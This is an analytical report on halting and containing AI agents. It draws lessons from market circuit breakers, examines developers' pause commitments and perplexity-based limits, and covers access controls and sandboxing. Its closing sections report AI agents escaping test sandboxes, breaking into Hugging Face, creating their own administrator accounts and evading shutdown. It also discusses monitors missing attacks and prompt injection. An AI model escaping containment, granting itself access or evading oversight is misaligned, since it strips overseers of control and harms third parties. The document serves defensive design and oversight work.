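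The same mechanism was triggered often, so there is more evidence. Figures from Hild (2011), an official at the futures regulator, add up to 77 pauses at CME in 2010, including 8 in share-index and other equity contracts. A useful study would compare how prices moved after these pauses with how they moved when the market nearly triggered one. Five seconds may also be the wrong length for other kinds of shock. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news.

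The pause covered futures but not the shares themselves, and some shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in a falling share, but other exchanges did not have to follow it. Donohue believes that orders moved to exchanges with fewer buyers. More than two minutes after the futures pause, shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), was more cautious in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, telling Congress that some people blamed the slowdown for driving orders away, while others thought it had attracted buyers.

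A halt covering every exchange did exist, but it was not triggered. It required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones share index, and the largest fall that day was 9.16 percent. Even a 10 percent fall would not have been enough, because the threshold after 2:30 p.m. was 20 percent. The original version, introduced after the 1987 crash, used a fixed number of points, and exchanges switched to percentages after it was first triggered in October 1997. A 500-point drop is 25 percent of an index at 2,000 but only 5 percent of one at 10,000. As a business grows, a fixed limit on an agent's spending or actions will go out of date in the same way.

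Trading firms' own automatic halts made the crash worse. Many firms had programs that paused when prices moved strangely, which protected each firm from buying on bad data. FOW reports that buyers disappeared when many of these programs paused together. A similar problem could arise if thousands of companies ran AI agents with the same trigger. If one odd data feed suspended every agent that ordered stock for supermarkets, shelves could empty even though each company had acted prudently.

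### Limits before the trade

US regulators responded to the crash partly with more halts. From June 2010, exchanges had to pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. In 2013 regulators began replacing these pauses with price bands, which block trades too far from a recent average price. For most large companies, the band is 5 percent above or below that average during most of the day. Trading continues inside the band and pauses only if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds. A band would have blocked the one-cent sale without halting other trades, much as a gateway can block one bad refund while the agent keeps working.

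In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. Their systems must be reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

The rule was in force on August 1, 2012, when the broker Knight Capital lost control of its order-sending program. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to an update that a technician had installed on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code once had a built-in halt, a counter that stopped it from sending orders when it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never tested whether the old code still stopped.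 In 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Senior employees at Knight watched a large position build up as the market opened, but their screen did not display the limits, so they had to know them by heart. They also had no instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system. An internal program had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to them too.

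By a rough estimate, an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit might have held Knight's loss to around $140,000. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions over 45 minutes, or nearly $2.5 million per second, a pace that would have taken the account past its limit in under a second. The final loss was about 7 percent of the positions, and the estimate applies the same percentage to $2 million. The account also held other trades, and a real stop would have taken a moment to act, but the loss would still have been a tiny fraction of $460 million.

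Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the new rule. The SEC (2013) also criticized the firm's review of its safeguards. Staff had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order-sending program itself malfunctioned. A company reviewing its AI agents could make the same mistake by testing each existing limit without looking for actions that no limit covers.

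### Does a nearby threshold speed the fall?

A halt can encourage the behavior it is meant to stop if people know where the threshold is. An investor who expects trading to halt soon may sell now, while it is still possible. That pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives others the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model how it could increase price swings and make a halt more likely.

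China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. Under new rules, a 5 percent fall in the main share index halted trading nationwide for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on January 4, the first day of trading under the rules, and again on January 7, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the system that evening and acknowledged a magnet effect. The thresholds were so close that anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to sell the moment trading resumed. But investors were also worried about a falling currency and a slowing economy that week, so the halts were probably not the only cause.

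Statistical evidence is less clear. In 2003 David Cho and colleagues reported that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they neared the daily upper limit, but found only weak signs of a similar acceleration towards the lower limit. An AI agent has no exact equivalent of a trader's fear of being locked in, but one that can see it has ten actions left might skip its checks to finish in time. Designers could test for this by giving agents the same task both with and without showing them how many actions remain.

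### The arithmetic of false alarms

A trigger that classifies almost every run correctly can still be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million runs a day, 10 of them dangerous, and the trigger fires on 90 percent of the dangerous runs and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Each day it would fire on 9 dangerous runs and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Stopped | Not stopped | Total |
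|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| All runs | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

The trigger stops about 1,009 runs, but only 9 of them, or roughly one in 112, are dangerous, because harmless runs are so much more common. For half of the stops to be justified, the misfire rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 111,000.

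If a person needs five minutes to review each stopped run, reviewing takes 84 hours a day, which requires about 11 full-time employees. After a few weeks in which 111 of every 112 alarms were false, many reviewers would probably restart runs, including dangerous ones, without looking closely.

The trigger's value depends on how much a needless stop costs. If each one causes $10 of delay, the 1,000 false alarms cost $10,000 a day, and the trigger is worth having if stopping a dangerous run saves more than about $1,100 on average. If each needless stop costs $10,000, for instance by shutting down a factory line, the saving has to exceed $1.1 million. A company can tolerate many false alarms when the stop is mild. Holding an agent's outgoing messages for a minute costs much less than shutting the agent down, and it may prevent the same leak.

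A second check can also reduce false alarms. If it confirms 90 percent of the dangerous runs that reach it and only 1 percent of the harmless ones, the company stops about 18 runs a day, of which 8 are dangerous. But the response is slower, and the company misses roughly one more dangerous run each day. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both rely on similar AI models.

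The 90 percent catch rate may be optimistic, because the Anthropic monitoring described earlier never caught half of the simulated attacks. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks, but it would also stop more harmless runs.

### When a sudden stop does harm

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, using an escalator, a process plant, a railway and AI agents as examples. Stopping an escalator usually makes riders safer, but a sudden stop can injure them, so some escalators slow down gradually for ordinary halts. Even a simple machine may therefore need a separate stop for emergencies.

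A process plant, such as a refinery, holds materials that are hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or leak the operator wanted to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the order of shutdown steps in advance, and sensors start the shutdown automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. In a common design, a loss of power also moves the plant toward its safe state.

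Stopping one train changes what is safe for the trains around it, and where it stops matters too. Perez explains that on modern trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform. Carrying on is usually safer than leaving people in a tunnel, provided they know that someone has heard them. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

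AI agents can combine all these difficulties. An agent that is moving customer records between two databases may leave them split between the two if it stops suddenly, so it needs an orderly shutdown like a refinery's. Other programs may depend on its work, as trains depend on a clear track. It also acts through tools and services that belong to different companies, so a halt in one place can leave activity running elsewhere. Unlike a train, a capable agent may also try to get around the stop.

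Stopping an agent does not cancel the instructions it has already sent. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that passes a payment instruction to another system before it is halted. The business must then find out whether the payment has gone through and whether it can be cancelled. The article also cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to cut network access and the agent's links to the infrastructure running its model, as well as stop the agent's own processes. If staff restart the agent before checking for unfinished transactions and scheduled work, the same problem may recur.

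A safe state also has to last. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Too few hand brakes were set to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Switching off a misbehaving AI agent could likewise remove a protection, if the agent was also blocking an intruder from a company's network.

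The designer of a halt therefore needs to know what the agent is doing when the trigger fires. One answer is to prepare two stops. An immediate one would withdraw the agent's permission to start anything new, and a slower one would let a separate, simpler program finish or reverse the work in progress. Leaving this work to the agent would be risky, since the halt may have fired because the agent is no longer trustworthy.

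### Which harms can have a trigger

A trigger works best on harm that grows in countable steps, can be measured without relying on the agent, and does little damage before reaching the threshold. Unwanted share purchases meet all three conditions, but other harms meet only some.

| Type of harm | Can a trigger catch it in time? |
|---|---|
| Many wrong payments, messages or deletions | Yes, with a counter outside the agent |
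| One irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a file | Only if the check comes before the act |
| A leak or deception made up of ordinary-looking messages | Sometimes, with a monitor that judges content |
| Small harms spread over many users or runs | Only if someone adds up the results across all of them |
| Harm that nobody has thought of | Only by luck, if it also sets off a general limit |

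Small, scattered harms are easy to overlook because each run may stay within its limits. If an agent overcharges 100,000 customers by $2 each, no single bill looks alarming, but the total is $200,000. A trigger on the average bill could catch this if the company knew roughly what the average should be.

General limits offer some protection against surprises such as the vending-machine agent's order of live fish. But no general limit will catch an unforeseen harm that costs nothing, takes one step and uses a permitted tool.

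A company can test some of this before it relies on a halt. To measure false alarms, it can run the trigger for a few weeks without connecting it to the halt mechanism, and record which runs the trigger would have stopped. At a million runs a day, even one day gives a good estimate of the false alarm rate. Dangerous runs are too rare for this method, so testers have to create some in an isolated copy of the system. People who did not design the trigger should create these runs, because its designers will tend to test for the dangers they already had in mind.

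The safe state needs its own test. Testers can stop an agent at several hundred random moments during realistic tasks, then check whether every record is intact, every payment accounted for and every helper program inactive. They should repeat the test with the network disconnected and the agent's most important tool disabled, since real emergencies often begin that way. If one stop in 50 damages the records, the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example would cause about 20 such failures a day, more than the number of dangerous runs the trigger was meant to catch.

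## Do developers keep promises to stop made in advance?

Several developers have promised to stop training a model if it becomes dangerous before they can make it safe. So far, they have paused only when they chose to, and for as long as they chose. Anthropic made the best-known promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026.

### How an if-then commitment works

In an if-then commitment, a developer names a dangerous capability, a test for it, and the safeguards required before going further. The developer agrees to pause if the test finds the capability and the safeguards are not ready. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. Testers could have novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without. If 10 percent succeed without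 it and 35 percent with it, the model has raised the success rate by 25 percentage points. The developer should have decided beforehand how large a rise is too much.

Developers have reason to decide early because stopping gets harder to accept as a model nears completion. By then the company has spent the money, customers are waiting, and a rival may be weeks behind. A promise made years earlier requires little sacrifice at the time, and breaking it later would at least embarrass the company.

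Nothing outside the company enforces a developer's promise to stop, so it is not a boundary control in the full sense. The developer chooses the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the rule, whereas an agent cannot raise its own spending limit if the bank enforces it.

### What Anthropic promised and what it dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with protections that had to be ready before a model reached the matching level of capability. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes this as a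 commitment to pause both development and deployment.

The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. But this was the easier part of the promise to keep, since the protections were ready and Anthropic did not have to stop training.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause. It was the fourth revision in 29 months, according to the policy's changelog. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as allowing more flexible responses. The new policy also provides for regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and external review.

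Anthropic gave two main reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. It said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for, and that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (Firstpost) reports that the company also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

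In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some of them now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic's argument about the weakest developers is reasonable, since a pause by one company does little good if a less careful one takes the lead. But competition was the main pressure a promise made in advance was supposed to withstand, and Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023. If it was willing to stop only when others did, it should have said so in the policy from the start.

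### Exceptions for competitors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made allowances for competition in their own policies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework commits the company to halting further development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. This commitment is firmer than any left in Anthropic's policy. But the framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, provided OpenAI publicly discloses that it is doing so.

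Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, let the company choose between pausing work and taking other steps, such as running more precise tests, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. A February 2025 revision added that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

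In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that such frameworks had focused more on releasing finished models than on what happens during development. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI now also writes a "safety case", a structured argument that the work will be safe, before any major run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable. The check now comes before training, but OpenAI still judges its own argument.

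### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

A dispute in November 2026 shows how much depends on who interprets the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration", as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

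A few days later, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the corresponding threshold. Mowshowitz rejects that conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, although METR's main estimate was for a different internal model of fairly similar ability. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

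The threshold is part of the problem, because whether "dramatic acceleration" has occurred is much easier to dispute than a rise of 25 percentage points in a weapons test. But even a precise number would not have forced a pause here, since Anthropic had already dropped the requirement to pause.

### Pauses that companies chose for themselves

Developers do sometimes stop. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it again halted training in September, along with testing, of its strongest models while it improved safety and security, and that this had a "real competitive cost".

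On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continued and that Amodei promised a longer delay if security progress was unsatisfactory by January.

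These pauses show that a company will accept some delay, which counts against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. They are weaker evidence about whether developers keep promises, because the companies did not attribute them to a capability threshold fixed beforehand. They are also hard to check, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. The article does give one reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

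### From single promises to shared ones

A company that will not stop alone might stop if its rivals did too. Anthropic said in June 2026 that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify each other's compliance. It warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Quartz, 2026).

The following month, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's Shane Legg. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*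 stresses that the text does not call for a pause. It also contains no promise to stop that the signatories could break.

Amodei went further on September 12 in an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites two changes since the summer: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The essay proposes three steps:

- outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do;
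- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Perez says the plan includes "coordinated capability checkpoints", in effect points where developers would confirm that safety had kept up before going further. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI endorsed the essay the same day. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because the other steps depend on rivals and governments.

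Governments were less welcoming. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition worsens the risks but questions whether the industry should police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect large firms from new competitors.

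The cartel charge also matters legally. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop making products, and Lawfare explains that it would be automatically illegal if a US court treated it as a restriction of output. The risk depends on how the pause is designed. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails a safety test should pause and tell the others, who would then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The paper's four versions range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law, which would not need a private deal between rivals.

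*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published with the November delay, calls for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human direction. According to Tech Trenches, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest one it wants Congress to impose. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

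### Perplexity as the yardstick

Developers can't hold to a shared limit unless they agree on how to measure it. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to prove at each limit that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman named perplexity, used alongside other tests, as the most promising basis for these limits.

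Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Testers take the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next and average the results:

**Log-perplexity (also called loss) = the average of −ln *p*. Perplexity = e raised to that average.**

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

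OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for that model. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 and proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they can better understand and monitor their models.

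The argument for this measure is that models outgrow ordinary tests, while better prediction has brought new abilities for years. It also works regardless of how much of the research AI does itself. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who considers the measure better than a limit on training compute alone, because developers keep getting more from the same computing power.

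Pachocki admits that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Companies use different test texts, and OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so a rival cannot reproduce them. Perplexity also doesn't capture the gains from training a model to reason step by step. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so small improvements near it could bring large jumps in ability.

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's version of a general capability index, on which higher is better. The Chinese technology site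 IT之家 reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Kaplan also argues that developers could game the measure, for instance by training less on the kind of text in the test and more on the skills they want to sell. A limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores.

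Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Kaplan's main objection does not depend on trusting either company, because Pachocki concedes the same gap. The figures show that perplexity cannot be the only limit, though it could still be one of two. Both GPT-4.5 and o3 would have triggered a rule that stopped development at a loss below 0.89 or an index score above 145. Kaplan favors combining capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and resident outside auditors.

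### What would make a promise binding

Good intentions may not be enough to make developers pause. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue. If only one continues, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each gains 1 more by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 1 instead of 3. A penalty larger than 1 for continuing makes pausing the better choice. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 2.

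Matching promises therefore help only if someone can check them and violations have consequences. Embedded evaluators could do the checking, but their independence matters. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator with a contract that size has reason to avoid offending its client. Paying evaluators through a public body and giving them the right to publish findings without the company's redactions would reduce that problem.

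Penalties for breaking these promises are still small. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company can remove a promise before breaking it. A company can also promise little in the first place. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticizes Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding terms on models used inside the company. A stronger law would set minimum terms and delay any loosening, for example by a year, so that a company could not weaken a rule just as it began to apply.

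A developer's promise to stop proves little until the conditions for stopping are met. Evidence that the developer had kept it would require an outside evaluator to find that a model had crossed a threshold published beforehand without the required safeguards in place. The developer would then have to stop while a competitor continued, leave the rule unchanged, and resume only after the evaluator confirmed the safeguards. Records of chip use could show whether training had stopped or had continued under another name.

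Anthropic's 14-day rule allows a smaller test without waiting for an emergency. Evaluators could examine the logs from the two weeks after the next frontier model finishes training and publish how much of the model's use went to research on more capable successors, counting disputed cases separately.

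## Do limits on access hold against capable agents?

Software enforces an access limit by blocking the agent's requests, so the limit doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. It fails if the software has a gap and the agent finds it. This happened at two leading developers in 2026. Anthropic's agents reached the internet because an error had left test environments open. OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown software flaws, and got out again within days of a repair. Correct settings would have prevented Anthropic's failures but probably not all of OpenAI's.

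### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company's agent has to pay a supplier's $1,840 invoice. The agent first proves its identity with a cryptographic key, a secret it uses to sign messages so that others can check the signature but not forge it. The company keeps a register of its agents and refuses any agent whose key is not listed.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with US, UK, Canadian and New Zealand agencies in May 2026, recommends giving every agent a separate identity. If ten agents share one identity, a company cannot tell from its records which of them made a payment, and it cannot cut off one without cutting off all ten.

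The agent also needs a credential, a kind of digital pass. When a clerk assigns the invoice, a permission service issues a credential for that task alone. It lets this agent make one payment of up to $1,840 to this supplier within the next ten minutes. The clerk cannot widen those terms, because the finance director decides what the service may issue.

The agent's model then drafts the payment request, and its software sends the request and the credential to a gateway outside the agent, like the one Brooker describes. The gateway runs four checks:

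- Is the signature genuine, and is the agent on the register?
- Is the credential still valid?
- Do the action, payee and amount match the credential?
- Do the company's own records show an unpaid invoice for that amount?

The gateway blocks the request if any answer is no or any check gets no reply. If every answer is yes, it adds the bank password, which the agent never sees, and forwards the request. It then records the payment in a log that the agent cannot edit.

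The gateway has to run these checks on every request. Some systems check permission once and remember the answer, so an agent can keep working after an administrator has withdrawn its access. If a system remembers the answer for ten minutes, an agent that makes 300 requests a minute could send up to 3,000 after losing permission. The Australian Signals Directorate describes how an attacker could exploit this weakness in a customer support agent and then reach billing and refunds.

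An agent with valid credentials can still carry out an illegitimate request. In another of the guidance's examples, someone asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which could reveal an intruder, because it has the right to do so even though the person does not. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. A gateway can prevent it by checking the rights of both the person and the agent, and allowing only what both may do.

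### Sandboxes and separate roles

The gateway can check only the requests that pass through it, so a sandbox has to close the other routes. A simple sandbox separates the agent's programs from others on the same machine, but they all use the same operating system, and a flaw in it may let the agent out. A virtual machine gives the agent a simulated computer with its own operating system, which leaves fewer shared parts to attack.

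Most agents would be useless in a completely sealed sandbox, because the model usually runs on other machines and the agent may need documents or extra software. Each service the agent can reach is another possible way out, especially if that service has internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to allow one connection by default, to the model, and to keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox.

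Companies can also divide a job between agents. An agent that reads incoming email may encounter a prompt injection, which is text containing hidden instructions meant to take control of it. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. In the invoice example, a reader agent would open the supplier's email but have no power to pay or send anything. It would fill in a form with a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. A second agent would make the payment without seeing the email.

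The separation works only if the form is strict, because a "comments" field could carry the hidden instructions from one agent to the other. A dishonest supplier could also get a false amount onto the form, so the gateway compares the amount with the company's own records.

The guidance recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agreement between agents may be less reliable than it appears, because in the July incident, according to OpenAI, agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. Approving agents would probably be more reliable if they saw only the request and the company's records, not messages from the agent requesting approval.

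### Taking access back

Revoking access takes effect quickly if every service checks with the gateway before acting. But some services accept any credential that has a valid signature and has not expired, so they will keep accepting a revoked credential until it expires. This is the main reason to give credentials short lifetimes.

An agent can extend access past a credential's expiry by delegating to a helper. Suppose each credential lasts ten minutes, and an agent passes some of its access to a helper just before its own credential expires. If the helper does the same, a third agent could still be working almost 30 minutes after the first credential was issued. To prevent this, no helper's credential may outlast the one it came from, and the permission service must record who gave access to whom, so that canceling one credential also cancels every credential derived from it. The Australian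 Signals Directorate recommends setting expiry times and keeping such a record whenever one agent delegates to another.

An agent may also have several kinds of access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organizations to count access keys, permissions that link one online service to another, and sessions where the agent is already logged in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Changing a password may not end such a session.

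A capable agent may have access that nobody granted. During the July response, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created for themselves. Canceling only the credentials OpenAI had issued could have left those accounts working.

Revoking an agent's access, like halting it, does not cancel instructions it has already sent, because a service usually checks permission when it accepts an instruction and not again when it carries it out. If the invoice agent schedules a payment at 4:55 p.m. for the next morning and an administrator revokes its access at 5:00, the bank will still pay because it holds a valid instruction from the company.

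The bank could check again before paying, but then retiring an old agent would cancel every legitimate payment it had scheduled. Another option is to keep a list of the instructions still pending at outside services and give a separate program permission to cancel them. After a revocation, that program could suspend everything on the list until a person had reviewed it. This would not help with an email that has already arrived or a file that someone has already copied.

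### What the cyber agencies recommend

In their joint guidance, the agencies tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organizations should give an agent little access at first and widen it as the agent proves reliable. An agent that is unsure should stop and ask a person. People should approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Until standards mature, the agencies want organizations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

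"Low-risk" is hard to judge because the risk depends on the agent's access as well as its task. The guidance gives a hypothetical example of a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have taken these actions.

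The NCSC, which helped write the joint guidance, published interim advice on August 20 after several incidents with AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC warns organizations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model, and says agents may find weaknesses in the controls that confine them. For riskier uses, it recommends a robust sandbox that blocks network connections by default where possible. It also recommends running the agent, its supporting services and the model separately where practical, so that a break-in at one does not expose the others. It says organizations should name someone responsible for each agent's operations and be able to halt its activity immediately. The NCSC plans to replace this advice with formal guidance.

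Most of these recommendations come from ordinary computer security and have a long record against human attackers, but a much shorter one against AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners concede that gaps in current testing methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

### Nvidia's OpenShell and Sentry

On September 28, the chipmaker Nvidia released a free set of tools that puts some of this advice into practice (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents*). One of its two main parts, OpenShell, runs groups of agents in isolated sandboxes, traces what they do and enforces rules from outside the model. The other, Nvidia Sentry, is supposed to extend this control to the hardware and computing power behind the agents.

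OpenShell is open source, so outsiders can look for flaws in it, and it also runs on Intel processors. Wheatley calls it "watertight", but that describes what a sandbox should be and is not a test result. Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on, so it gains if companies feel safe enough to use more agents.

An independent test of OpenShell would let capable agents attack it on machines that Nvidia did not set up. For Sentry, testers would measure the time from an agent's first forbidden action until its last process stopped, because isolating an agent quickly does little good if the alarm comes late.

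### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's technical report gives a detailed timeline of how the company's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | After an earlier break-in to an internal service, staff take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
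| 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 19, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the evaluation |
| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |
| 23 | Staff report that all work with the main model's family has stopped |
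| 29 | Staff find one more version of the model running and shut it down |

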